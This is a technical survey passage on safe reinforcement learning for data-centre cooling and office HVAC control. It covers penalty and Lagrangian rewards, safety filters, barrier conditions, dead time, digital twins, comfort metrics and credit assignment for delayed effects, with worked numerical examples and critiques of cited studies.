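r = λ_T Σ exp(−λ₁(T − T_C)²) − λ_P P − λ_S Σ ([T − T_U]₊ + [T_L − T]₊)

T is the air temperature at a sensor, T_C is its target and P is the power of the whole data centre, servers included. The last term is the penalty. It is zero while the temperature stays between T_L and T_U, and then grows by the same amount for every degree outside that range. (The published formula has a plus sign before this term, which would reward the controller for leaving the range. The text calls the term a penalty, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

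In the first tests, the target was 21°C, the range was 19.5°C to 22.5°C, and each degree outside it reduced the reward by 0.1. Saving 10 kilowatts increased the reward by the same amount, assuming that the formula takes power in watts. The safety limit was 32°C, but the formula did not change at that temperature, so warming from 31.5°C to 32.5°C reduced the reward no more than warming from 26°C to 27°C.

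With this reward and no other protection, the controller broke the 32°C limit more than 1,000 times in 50 simulated days of learning, sometimes by over 15°C. Lowering the target didn't solve the problem, because a controller that starts with no knowledge of the room has to overheat it to learn the penalty for doing so.

### A weight that training adjusts

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that rises when violations exceed an allowance and falls when they stay below it. After each batch of experience, training updates the multiplier λ:

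λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (violation − allowance))

In the example above, suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and the controller accumulates 4 degree-hours of violation against an allowance of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier becomes 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5. Breaking the limit still saves 5 units but now incurs a penalty of 7.5, so the controller complies without the engineer having to calculate the break-even multiplier of 1.67.

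If the remaining violations fall to 1, they match the allowance and the multiplier stays at 2.5. If they fall to zero, the multiplier drops by 0.5 at each update. After two updates it is 1.5, and the controller again scores better by breaking the limit. The controller can therefore alternate between staying within the limit and breaking it while meeting the allowance on average.

Limiting the average violation may be a mistake, because an allowance of one degree-hour a day permits 29 days without violations followed by 30 degree-hours in one afternoon, which could shut servers down. The multiplier also increases only after violations occur. If it keeps adapting during operation, a mild winter can reduce it to zero, and the first hot week then begins with no penalty.

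### The nearest safe action

A safety filter acts on the command itself. The usual version projects an unsafe action onto the safe set, which means replacing it with the closest action that passes the check:

a_safe = the a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖², subject to predicted temperature(a′) ≤ limit

Suppose fan speed and valve opening each range from 0 to 1, and the filter's model predicts a temperature in °C of 31 − 4 × fan speed − 3 × valve opening. The limit is 27°C. The learner proposes a fan speed of 0.50 and a valve opening of 0.40, for which the model predicts 27.8°C. The nearest safe action is a fan speed of 0.628 and a valve opening of 0.496, which brings the prediction down to 27°C. Raising only the fan speed would require a larger change, from 0.50 to 0.70.

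The nearest action doesn't necessarily use the least energy. If opening the valve takes little energy, leaving the fan alone and opening the valve further might be better, but the formula measures only distance. The correction also ends exactly on the limit. If the model's errors are as often too low as too high, about half of the corrected actions will end slightly above the limit, so a filter needs a margin.

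BCOOLER discarded unsafe candidates before choosing among the rest, which avoided the projection. Google's two-layer verification could reject a command but didn't search for the nearest safe one. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the data-centre operator Equinix, where reinforcement learning makes small airflow changes and guardrails keep its recommendations within safe limits.

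### The simulated comparison

Wang and colleagues' controller chose the temperature and flow of the air supplied to the servers every 15 minutes. Before it began learning by trial and error, they trained it to imitate the existing controller by minimising the average squared difference between the two controllers' actions. This initial training reduced the time the reward took to level off from about 400 simulated days to about 50, and it also reduced violations.

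They then added a filter based on the physics of the room. Its simplest model was:

room temperature = supply air temperature + c × server power ÷ airflow

The constant c was fitted to records of normal operation. This steady-state filter assumes the room reaches its final temperature within each 15-minute period. The transient filter calculates how the temperature changes during the period. A third filter also assumes that server power will rise as fast as it ever did in the records.

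The physics lets the filter extrapolate to temperatures that the old controller never allowed. A neural network trained on the same safe records predicted unsafe conditions badly. Its average error fell below 0.5°C only after training on random actions, including unsafe ones, and operators don't want to collect that data. The transient model had an average error below 0.9°C using safe records alone.

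The most realistic test used a six-day record of server load from a data centre with 4,000 servers.

| Controller | Average power | Saving | Violations | Median size of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's built-in controller | 110.7 kW | – | Not reported | – |
| Penalties only | 79.5 kW | 28.2% | 3,446 | 4.46°C |
| Transient filter | 81.3 kW | 26.6% | 42 | 0.65°C |
| Transient filter, fastest rise in server power | 82.2 kW | 25.7% | 18 | 0.34°C |

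Setting the filter to assume the fastest rise on record more than halved the remaining violations and used 1.2% more power. But the records covered only six days, four used to find that rise and two replayed as the test, so a sharper rise than any recorded could still cause violations.

In a simpler test with the same load pattern every day, the number of violations depended heavily on the filter's model. The transient filter allowed five violations in 50 days of learning. Based on the published ratios, penalties alone allowed about 500 and the steady-state filter about 450. In a second cooling system, which cools the air directly with refrigerant, the steady-state filter allowed roughly 40% more violations than penalties, but they were smaller. Three-quarters were under 2.4°C, while three-quarters of those with penalties were under 9.1°C. Wang and colleagues attribute the filter's worse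 performance in that system to the assumption that the room settles within 15 minutes.

They also tried waiting for a violation and then switching to the coldest air and the highest airflow. With this fallback, the first cooling system had about 360 violations, many of them large, because the switch happened only after the room was too hot.

The energy savings over the built-in controller are less convincing than the safety comparison. The built-in controller could change only the supply air temperature, while the learned controllers could also change the airflow. Much of the saving came from the fans inside the simulated servers, which slowed down when the supply air was cooler. The differences between the learned controllers are better evidence because these controllers all ran in the same simulator and could choose from the same settings.

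The comparison may also understate how well penalties can work. Wang and colleagues varied the target and some of the weights but reported only one penalty weight, 0.1, in a reward that didn't include the 32°C limit. A steeper penalty that began just below 32°C might have done much better.

Learning in a simulator also removes much of the objection to penalties, since overheating a simulated room does no harm. In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the reward and trained controllers in simulation for a range of limits and server loads. Another network generates a controller for any new combination within that range. The temperature exceeded its permitted range by less than 0.2°C on average, compared with 0.77°C to 8.78°C for the alternatives.

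Changing the limit is still awkward with a penalty. In a simulated 40-day test, the operating requirements changed twice, and controllers that had to retrain exceeded their limits by up to 4°C while retraining. Li and colleagues' system avoided this by preparing for the changes in advance. With a filter, an operator can enter a new limit and the next check will use it.

### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions

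A plain filter lets the temperature rise freely until the next step would cross the limit. Barrier methods slow it down earlier. They use a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge, such as h = 27 − T for a limit of 27°C. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the condition for systems that move in steps, which with c as a number between 0 and 1 is:

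h(next) ≥ (1 − c) × h(now)

With c at 0.2, the controller may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin below the 27°C limit in one step. From 26°C the temperature may rise to 26.2°C, but from 26.8°C it may rise only to 26.84°C. A controller that meets the condition at every step never crosses the limit.

Lyapunov methods use a function V that is zero at a target and positive everywhere else, and require it to shrink:

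V(next) ≤ (1 − c) × V(now)

If the target is 24°C and V = (T − 24)², then V is 4 at 26°C. With c at 0.2, V must fall to 3.2 or less, so the next temperature can be at most 25.79°C. This condition pushes the room towards 24°C even when 26°C would be safe and cheaper, whereas the barrier condition lets the controller stay at 26°C. Some Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning avoid this by applying the idea to accumulated violations instead of temperature.

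*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) describes a Lyapunov-based cooling controller from 2023 that measured compliance at each server rack instead of assuming one temperature for the whole room. Wang and colleagues assumed a single room temperature in their main tests, so those tests could not reveal a hot spot. In a separate simulation with 299 servers, their filter used a simplified model of the temperature at each point in the room. It saved about 14% of total power compared with a PID controller. A learner with no safety constraint saved 15.2%, so avoiding hot spots reduced the saving by about one percentage point.

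### How dead time defeats a one-step check

The barrier and Lyapunov conditions above constrain only the next reading. This is not enough when a command takes several steps to have any effect.

Suppose a cold aisle has a limit of 27°C and is warming by 0.3°C per step, and any change in cooling takes three steps to affect the temperature. At 26.5°C, the forecast for the next step is 26.8°C, so the action passes the check. At 26.8°C, the forecast is 27.1°C and the check fails. The controller orders full cooling, but earlier commands have already determined the next three temperatures, which are 27.1°C, 27.4°C and 27.7°C.

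A better one-step model would not help. During the dead time, no action changes the next reading, so an accurate model predicts the same temperature for every action. The filter therefore allows every action at 26.5°C and rejects every action at 26.8°C, which leaves no safe action to choose by the time it intervenes.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) handles input delay by checking a predicted state. The controller uses the current reading and the commands it has already sent to calculate where the system will be when a new command takes effect. In the cold aisle, it would add 0.9°C to the current temperature and check the result against the limit. If the aisle is already at 26.8°C, the check only confirms that a violation is coming, so the controller needs to run it from the start.

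Kiss and colleagues also point out that delay can make corrections too large as well as too late. A filter that ignores the dead time detects no improvement after its first correction, so it increases the cooling command at each step. The extra cooling then arrives all at once and overcools the aisle.

Prediction errors matter more over several steps than over one. Kiss and colleagues add a margin that is largest near the limit, and their guarantee holds as long as the effect of the errors stays within a known bound. They demonstrated the method on a simulated cruise control system, where the delay is much shorter than in a cooling plant.

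*Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that when a data centre cuts its cooling to help the power grid, a small prediction error can cause an immediate breach of the temperature limit. It lists several established remedies, including robust control, which stays within the limit for every error up to a chosen size, and chance constraints, which cap the probability of a violation. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4°C, keeping that probability below 5% means aiming 0.66°C below the limit.

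### Keeping a backup plan

A filter can also check whether the controller could still recover after an action. A predictive safety filter does this by simulating each proposed command followed by a backup plan, such as full cooling from the next step on. If the whole sequence stays within the limit and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain, the filter accepts the command and stores the plan. If a later command fails the check, the filter carries out the stored plan.

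The table shows both checks applied to the warming aisle, assuming that full cooling stops the rise as soon as it takes effect. If full cooling starts one step later, the temperature peaks 1.2°C above the current reading, because the aisle keeps warming through one step of waiting and three of dead time.

| Aisle now | Forecast for the next step | One-step check | Peak if full cooling starts next step | Check with backup plan |
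|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6°C | 25.9°C | Passes | 26.8°C | Passes |
| 25.9°C | 26.2°C | Passes | 27.1°C | Fails, so full cooling starts now |
| 26.2°C | 26.5°C | Passes | 27.4°C | Too late |
| 26.5°C | 26.8°C | Passes | 27.7°C | Too late |
| 26.8°C | 27.1°C | Fails | 28.0°C | Too late |

The backup check intervenes at 25.9°C, and the temperature peaks at 26.8°C. The one-step check intervenes three steps later, and the temperature reaches 27.7°C. Intervening earlier can waste some energy, since the warming might have stopped by itself.

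The backup plan also will not work if full cooling relies on a chiller that has failed, or if all the machines are already at full power. The filter's model must therefore track which machines are available, as well as the temperature.

### Testing actions in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to one site by updating it with sensor data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check actions before they reach the plant. DCVerse stores several controllers trained in the twin. During operation, each can propose an action, and the twin predicts its effect. The software replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action, then selects the best candidate. It can ask an engineer to approve that action, and the engineer may instead change it or choose a more conservative controller.

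Projection makes the plant follow a different policy from the one the learner trained, which can reduce the return. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to apply the corrections before testing the controllers in the twin and choosing among them. They also penalise violations during training, so the system combines penalties, a filter and a person.

The twin was built from a real data centre's equipment and records, and its average errors ranged from 0.5% to 2.9%, depending on the measurement. A controller that chose the temperature and fan speed of the room's cooling units used 3.08% less energy than standard rules, and one that also chose the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Throughout the test, both kept the air entering the servers at 18–27°C and 30–60% humidity.

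The abstract describes these as case studies on a real-world cooling system, but both the savings and the perfect compliance come from the twin. The two controllers differ by about one percentage point, while the twin's average error in the cooling plant's power is 1.86%. Some of that error cancels when both controllers run in the same twin. But the better controller used colder water, so an error in how the twin models cold water would affect mainly that controller.

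Training and testing in the same twin also makes mistakes harder to find, because a controller that exploits an error in the twin will still pass the test. Picking the best of several controllers makes this worse, because it favours the one whose performance the twin overestimates most. A test on the live plant, or at least in a separately built model, would be stronger evidence.

Human approval could catch some of these errors but is hard to sustain when the controller acts every few minutes. Engineers' time may be better spent approving new controllers or reviewing actions far outside the usual range.

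Simulation-only evidence is typical of the field. Ullah and colleagues classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had evidence from real equipment. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

### When the filter fails or hides a fault

A filter is only as reliable as its model and sensors, as the steady-state filter showed. Engineers can leave a safety margin, compare each predicted temperature with the measured one, and widen the margin when the errors grow. They can also give the filter its own model and sensors, so that an error in the learner's model or sensors doesn't also affect the filter.

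A safety filter on the AI's commands doesn't protect the plant from harmful commands issued by anyone else. Li and colleagues report that in October 2023, a manual error during a planned upgrade misconfigured the chilled-water system at an Equinix data centre in Singapore. The servers overheated and banking services went down.

Even with an accurate model, limits can conflict and leave no safe action, as they did in BCOOLER. Kiss and colleagues derive a test for when a temperature limit and an equipment limit cannot both be met. Engineers can run such a test during design and remove the conflict. For conflicts that arise in operation, they also need a response, such as BCOOLER's return to the existing rules.

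*DataCenterGym* (2026) uses slack variables, which let its planner exceed some limits at a cost:

minimise energy + w × s, subject to temperature ≤ limit + s and s ≥ 0

If the aisle cannot stay below 27°C but can stay below 27.3°C, the planner can set the slack s to 0.3°C and continue. The weight w is a fixed penalty, so, as before, if it is too low, the planner will exceed the limit to save energy even when it could have complied. DataCenterGym keeps its essential thermal and capacity limits hard and uses slack only for the others.

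A filter can also hide a bad objective. Suppose a reward counts energy but not temperature, and the learner proposes switching off the fans at every step. The filter raises them to the minimum safe speed each time. The temperature chart looks normal and the energy bill falls, so nobody investigates. The fault shows only when the filter's sensor fails or someone turns the filter off for maintenance. By then, the learner may have spent months without learning to keep the servers cool.

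The filter can prevent the learner from improving. If the lowest safe fan speed is 60%, the filter raises proposals of 20% and 40% to 60%. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the learner to prefer 40%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and finds it more harmful when the filter is part of the learner's policy than when it is treated as part of the environment.

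Penalising the correction can restore the missing information:

training reward = original reward − k × ‖proposed action − applied action‖²

With k at 1, the 20% proposal loses 0.16 and the 40% proposal loses 0.04. The learner now has a reason to move towards 60%, where the penalty disappears. Safe actions lose nothing, so the penalty doesn't distort the choice among them. But if the filter is too cautious, the learner will become too cautious as well, and the lost savings will be harder to notice because the filter no longer intervenes.

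Engineers can track how often the safety filter corrects the controller by logging each proposed action, the action the filter applied and the temperature it predicted would result. A controller that needs correcting in 2% of steps, mostly on hot afternoons, is probably working as intended. If the rate is 60%, either the objective rewards actions the operators don't want or the filter is blocking safe ones. Measured temperatures help distinguish the two cases. If the aisle ends close to the limit after most corrections, as predicted, the filter's model is probably sound and the objective needs attention. If the aisle regularly ends two degrees cooler than predicted, the filter is too strict.

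## Office buildings: weighing comfort, cost and carbon

An office controller can let temperatures drift more than a data centre controller can, so it can trade comfort against energy cost and carbon emissions. Someone has to decide how much each is worth. The Smart Buildings Control Suite, the public benchmark from Goldfeder and colleagues, gives comfort, cost and carbon each a weight in the reward.

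### Eleven buildings and a simulator

Google (2024) released the simulator along with recordings from three of its own buildings. The suite now covers 11 buildings in California, New York and Massachusetts, with one to four years of data from each.

The suite's simulator, like Meta's, calculates how heat flows through a building, in this case between small cells on a grid. One technician took less than three hours to set it up for a two-storey building with 173 devices. Goldfeder and colleagues then adjusted its physical constants to match two days of recordings from July 2023. Over the next day, the simulated temperatures were off by 0.56°C on average.

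Three summer days are a narrow test, especially for a controller that also runs the heating. Several of the fitted constants, including the density and heat capacity of the interior walls, ended up at the edge of the range the team allowed, which can mean they are compensating for something missing from the model. The team suspected this of the constant for heat loss at the outer walls, because the simulator left out radiant heat, which outside contributors have since added.

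In the simulated building, the team trained a controller with soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The controller set the temperatures of the hot water and of the air leaving the central air handlers. It scored 8% better than the building's existing rules, keeping rooms closer to their setpoints and using less electricity.

The controller also burned more gas, but total emissions fell because generating the electricity it saved would have released more carbon than the extra gas did. This result depends on the grid. If the controller replaces 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity with 1.5 kilowatt-hours of gas, and gas emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the added gas emits 0.3 kg. The swap then reduces emissions only if grid electricity emits more than 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour.

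All of this was done in simulation. Goldfeder and colleagues did not report deploying a trained controller in any of these buildings, though an appendix mentions initial live trials described on the project's webpage.

### How the reward combines three terms

The suite's reward at each five-minute step is:

R = u × C₁ + v × C₂ + w × C₃

C₁ measures comfort, C₂ energy cost and C₃ carbon emissions. Each ranges from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and the building's operator chooses the weights u, v and w.

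For comfort, each room has a temperature band between its heating and cooling setpoints. There is no penalty inside the band or when the room is empty. For an occupied room x degrees outside the band, the penalty is:

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(x − Δ)))

Here Δ is the distance at which the penalty reaches 0.5, and λ sets how steeply it rises. With both set to 2, the penalty is 0.12 at one degree outside the band, 0.50 at two degrees and 0.98 at four. (As printed, the formula gives an empty cold room the full penalty, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.)

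Because the penalty levels off at 1, a room that is already four degrees too cold can get much colder with almost no increase in the penalty. The controller can then improve its overall score by saving energy instead of heating that room. C₁ is also an average over all the rooms, so one unbearable room in 100 lowers it by only 0.01.

Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, changed both features for a competition that runs on the suite's simulator. Their penalty rises linearly for the first five degrees and then faster, with no maximum. It also weights each room by the number of people in it, so one badly heated room can dominate the score.

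The cost term divides the current cost of energy by what it would cost to run all the equipment at full power:

C₂ = −(electricity used × its price + gas used × its price) / (the same sum at full power)

The current price appears in both the numerator and the denominator of C₂, so much of its effect cancels out. Suppose a building can draw up to 200 kilowatts of electricity and 300 of gas, and is using 50 kilowatts of electricity and no gas. Gas costs 0.04 per kilowatt-hour. If the electricity price rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the owner pays three times as much, but C₂ only moves from −0.16 to −0.21.

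In an all-electric building, the price cancels out of the cost term completely, so the term doesn't reward the controller for moving cooling to cheaper hours. The carbon term has the same form, with emissions per kilowatt-hour in place of prices, so it has the same weakness when the grid's emissions vary by hour. Dividing by a fixed amount, such as the cost of full power at the year's highest price, would fix this.

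The division also affects how much each weight counts. If a building usually runs at a tenth of its full power, C₂ and C₃ stay near −0.1 while C₁ can fall to −1, so equal weights would not give the three goals equal influence.

### The delayed airflow rebound

In the suite's simulations, Goldfeder and colleagues found that heavy weights on cost and carbon could lead the controller to save gas first and waste electricity later. The waste comes from the variable air volume (VAV) boxes, which control the air entering each room. Each has a damper to adjust the airflow and a small hot-water coil to warm the air. The sequence is:

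1. The controller lowers the hot-water temperature.
2. The boiler burns less gas in the next step, so the reward improves at once.
3. The rooms stay warm for a while because of the heat stored in the building.
4. The coils now warm the air less, so the VAV boxes call for more of it.
5. The fans speed up, and electricity use climbs well after the decision that caused it.

The extra fan power can be large. Suppose a room at 21°C receives air at 35°C, which is 14 degrees warmer. If cooler water lowers the air temperature to 28°C, the difference is only 7 degrees, so the box needs twice as much air to deliver the same heat. If fan power rises with the cube of airflow, doubling the airflow takes eight times the power.

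The learning algorithm has trouble connecting the fan energy to the water temperature. The gas saving follows the decision immediately and looks much the same every time. By the time the fans speed up, the controller has chosen several more settings, and the weather and occupancy have also affected the airflow. The controller's observations don't help much, because it received counts of the temperature readings in each one-degree range, which don't show which rooms are cooling, and no sensor measures the heat left in the walls.

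Discounting is probably not the main cause. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a penalty half an hour in the future keeps 94% of its weight.

### What changing the weights does

Goldfeder and colleagues give u + v ≥ 0.6 as an example of weighting cost and carbon too heavily. But in their formula, u is the weight on comfort, so they probably meant v + w. They publish no measurements of the rebound at different weights.

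The table uses invented numbers to show how the three weights, which add up to 1, could matter. Lowering the water temperature improves the cost and carbon terms by 0.10 each at first, worsens comfort by 0.15, and later worsens cost and carbon by 0.16 each through the fans. The controller has learned the effects on gas and comfort but not the later effect of the fans.

| Weight on cost and carbon (v + w) | Value without the fan energy | Value with the fan energy | What the controller does |
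|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.13 | Leaves the water alone |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.11 | Leaves the water alone |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.10 | Could do either |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.08 | Lowers the water temperature |

Once the fans are included, lowering the water temperature is a bad choice in every row. Raising the weights on cost and carbon increases the value of the gas saving, but also the penalty for the fan energy. A controller that had learned the full consequences would therefore keep the water temperature unchanged at any of these weights.

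Reducing the weights on cost and carbon improves the controller's behavior without correcting what it has learned. At a combined weight of 0.4, only the comfort penalty stops it from lowering the water temperature. That penalty disappears when the building is empty, so the controller could make the same mistake again before people arrive in the morning. The challenge weights comfort at 0.6 and cost and carbon at 0.2 each, which puts it in the second row.

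Some of the early gain may also come from a fault in the simulator. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (Shieh and Fu, 2026) describes a billing error that other competitors found in the challenge. The simulator charges for gas according to the hot-water setpoint, but the coils draw heat from the water in the tank, so a controller gets free heat when it sets the setpoint below the tank's temperature. When Shieh and Fu corrected the error, the competition's PID baseline scored 5.6% worse on one set of buildings. If the suite's earlier simulations contained the same error, part of the reward for lowering the water temperature did not reflect a real saving.

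### Three ways to measure comfort

The suite's comfort term uses a temperature band. Designers can also measure comfort with a formula that predicts how occupants feel, or with occupants' complaints and thermostat changes.

| Measure | Based on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature band | Air temperature | Humidity, draughts, sunlight and differences within the band |
| Predicted mean vote | Six physical and personal inputs | Differences between people, and errors in the assumed inputs |
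| Complaints and thermostat changes | What people do | People who stay silent, and discomfort before anyone acts |

As with BCOOLER's limits, a controller that saves energy tends to stay at the edge of the temperature band. In a simulated cooling test by Goldfeder and colleagues, the controller kept the room close to the upper limit and cut air-side energy use by over 64%. They also cite research finding that office work slows down above about 23°C to 24°C. A band that extends above this range may therefore lower the energy bill but also slow people's work.

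The predicted mean vote (PMV) in the standard ISO 7730 estimates how warm or cold a large group of people would feel on average, on a scale from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot). It depends on air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. At 22°C in summer clothes, the PMV is about −0.75 for people sitting at desks and about 0 for people doing light work on their feet, a difference that a temperature band doesn't account for.

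A related formula converts PMV into the percentage of people likely to be dissatisfied. This is 17% at −0.75 and 5% even at 0, the perfect score, because PMV is an average.

Few buildings measure all six inputs. Yang and colleagues fixed the air speed, humidity and clothing in their office simulation and assumed that the walls were at the same temperature as the air, so only air temperature and activity could change the result. The formula was still more informative than a temperature band, but it could not account for draughts or changes in humidity.

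Occupants can report discomfort directly by complaining. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest raising a room's heating setpoint slightly after someone reports being cold and then letting it drift back, but they had not built this into the suite. In a slow building, a complaint can arrive hours after the decision that caused it, and one person may adjust a thermostat that ten others share. A controller rewarded for fewer complaints would also score well if uncomfortable people gave up complaining.

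In *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*, Lee, He and colleagues (2021) modelled comfort as the probability that a person feels cold, comfortable or hot at each air temperature, which allows for the fact that people respond differently to the same room. But their model depends only on air temperature, and they tested it on a single simulated office.

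### PIRS and the missing indoor temperature

Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, tested whether a reward based on PMV works better than simpler ones. They used a public simulation of five homes with batteries, all run by one controller. They trained the controller on 50,000 hourly steps, or about 5.7 simulated years, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The weights in the table are for energy use, comfort and a grid term that penalises using electricity when it is expensive. The other columns compare each controller with the rule-based one, which scores 1.00 on every measure; lower scores are better. Ramping measures how sharply the homes' demand rises and falls.

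| Reward | Weights | Electricity used | Cost | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed temperature penalty | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| Energy only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| Distance from 21°C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| PIRS, using PMV | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

PIRS did not beat the rule-based controller on any of these measures, and it did slightly worse than the hand-designed reward on all of them. Zaregarizi and Yavari acknowledge the gap between PIRS and the rule-based controller and attribute it to the short training. They emphasise that PIRS did much better than the other two rewards.

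That advantage may have little to do with PMV. The simulation did not provide indoor temperatures, so the PMV comfort formula used the outdoor temperature, which the controller cannot change. Air speed and activity were constant, and clothing depended only on the month. If humidity and surface temperature also came from the weather, the comfort term would be the same whatever the controller did, so it could not affect which action was best.

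A simpler explanation is that the two rewards that did best also gave the most weight to the grid term. Zaregarizi and Yavari argue that the comparison between PIRS and the hand-designed reward is still fair because both used outdoor temperature. But if neither comfort term depends on the controller's actions, the comparison cannot show which definition of comfort is better.

The energy-only result also suggests that training was too short. That controller was rewarded only for reducing energy use, yet it used more electricity than the two controllers with the largest grid weights. If so, the differences between the controllers are weak evidence about their rewards.

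### Air quality and empty rooms

The suite's reward leaves out air quality, which can matter to people as much as temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality scored 9 out of 10 as a cause of discomfort, compared with 8 for uncomfortable temperature.

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest using an American ventilation standard, which sets the minimum outdoor air for an office at 5 cubic feet per minute for each person plus 0.06 for each square foot. An office of 1,000 square feet with 10 people needs 50 + 60 = 110 cubic feet per minute. For stronger protection against infection, the allowance per person rises to 30 and the total to 360.

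Their suggested reward for meeting the minimum airflow rises along a smooth curve, but with airflow measured in cubic feet per minute, the curve would be almost a step. Even at their gentlest setting, the reward rises from 0.007 at 105 cubic feet per minute to 0.993 at 115. A controller that starts well below the minimum would therefore get almost no signal that more air is better.

Enforcing the minimum as a constraint avoids this problem, but the same limit should apply during training so that the controller learns how much it costs to heat or cool the extra outdoor air. The challenge uses a simple version of this constraint, keeping every damper at least 10% open and limiting recirculated air to 70%.

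Shieh and Fu show how air quality can suffer when it isn't part of the objective. Their controller for the challenge supplies the least air that will deliver the required heat. They adapted it to another simulator, which also reports carbon dioxide, and ran it on one office floor. It used less energy than the building's own controller and kept the rooms at better temperatures. But in two-week heating tests, versions of their controller exceeded the carbon dioxide limit by 272 to 4,767 ppm-hours per zone, while the building's own controller never exceeded it. The highest figure is equivalent to 500 parts per million over the limit for about nine and a half hours.

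The challenge also doesn't penalise cold when nobody is in the building, so Shieh and Fu's controller lets the temperature drift. In their coldest test, one zone fell to −30.3°C. Pipes in a real building would freeze, but the simulator doesn't model freezing.

Adding a target of 5°C for empty rooms worsened the controller's score by 0.7% to 5.1%, depending on the set of buildings. An owner would accept a worse score to avoid burst pipes, but a competitor trying to win has a reason to leave the target out.

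### Giving credit for delayed effects

With a safer or more complete reward, the controller still has to learn that the fan energy used in the airflow rebound came from its earlier decision. Suppose that lowering the water temperature changes the reward by +2 immediately, then by 0, −1 and −4 in the next three steps. The total is −3, so lowering the temperature is a bad choice.

With the usual one-step target, the action looks worth +2 early in training, when the controller's estimate of later rewards may still be close to zero. The estimate comes to reflect the later losses only gradually, as the controller learns the value of each step in between.

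A multi-step return adds up several actual rewards before using the estimate. With four steps, the controller gets the correct answer of −3 immediately. But those rewards also depend on sunshine, new arrivals and the controller's own later choices, so longer returns are noisier.

The TD(λ) method averages returns of different lengths. λ ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger value puts more weight on the longer returns. With no discounting and the later estimates at zero, the average in the example is +1.25 when λ is 0.5 and −1.73 when λ is 0.9. The averaging helps only if enough weight falls on returns long enough to include the fan energy.

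A held-action target uses a model to predict what would happen if the controller kept the same settings for several steps. Yang and colleagues take the first reward from the simulated building and calculate the later ones from the model's predictions. *ADAPT* does the same. Holding the settings fixed removes the noise from later decisions, but it can overstate a delayed penalty. For example, if the controller would have raised the water temperature again after ten minutes, the target includes a rebound that would not have happened.

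Controllers can also compare an action with a predicted baseline. Suppose a room would warm by 0.4 degrees in the next half hour without extra cooling, and extra cooling limits the rise to 0.3. The room still warms, but it ends up 0.1 degrees cooler than it would have been. Subtracting the same baseline from every option makes the effect of the action easier to separate from the effect of the weather, without changing which option is best.

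*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the reward. Before each training run, it simulates a conventional controller with a fixed setpoint and uses the result as the reference, so the learned controller isn't penalized just for training in a hot week or a leaky building.

Reward shaping gives the controller an earlier signal about a later cost. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged:

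extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential function Φ gives a value to each state of the system. In a heated building, it could be the value of the stored heat. If lowering the water temperature saves 2 on gas but the building loses heat worth 3, the controller immediately receives a shaped reward of about −1. It gets the 3 back when it later restores the heat.

Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. A poor estimate of the stored heat can therefore slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. If training stops after a fixed period, Φ has to be zero at the end, or the controller will receive extra reward for finishing with a warm building.

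Most additions to a reward can change which policy is best. PIRS describes its method as reward shaping, but its comfort term is a new goal, meant to change the best policy. A penalty for changing fan speeds also changes the objective, even if the designer adds it only to make the controller steadier.

### A test of held actions and predicted baselines

Yang and colleagues combined held-action targets with a predicted baseline in their November 2026 study. They simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, with a model calibrated on real records. Every five minutes, the controller set the fan in each zone to off, low, medium or high.

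They first trained a world model, a network that predicts how the building will change if the fans stay as they are, including how many people will be in each zone. The controller receives this forecast as an input and learns how much better or worse each change to the fans would be.

The reward combines occupants' predicted dissatisfaction, energy use and, in some tests, a penalty for changing the fan settings. Yang and colleagues compared their controller with model predictive control and eight other learning methods, training each with three random seeds. The comparison includes DreamerV3, a strong competitor that trains on sequences generated by its own world model.

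| Controller | Penalty for fan changes | Energy | People dissatisfied | Fan-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | No | 149.4 kWh | 9.9% | 8.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | No | 138.0 kWh | 7.1% | 6.9 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 155.0 kWh | 12.8% | 4.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | 137.6 kWh | 7.2% | 2.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, with a one-step target | Yes | 141.3 kWh | 7.9% | 3.0 |

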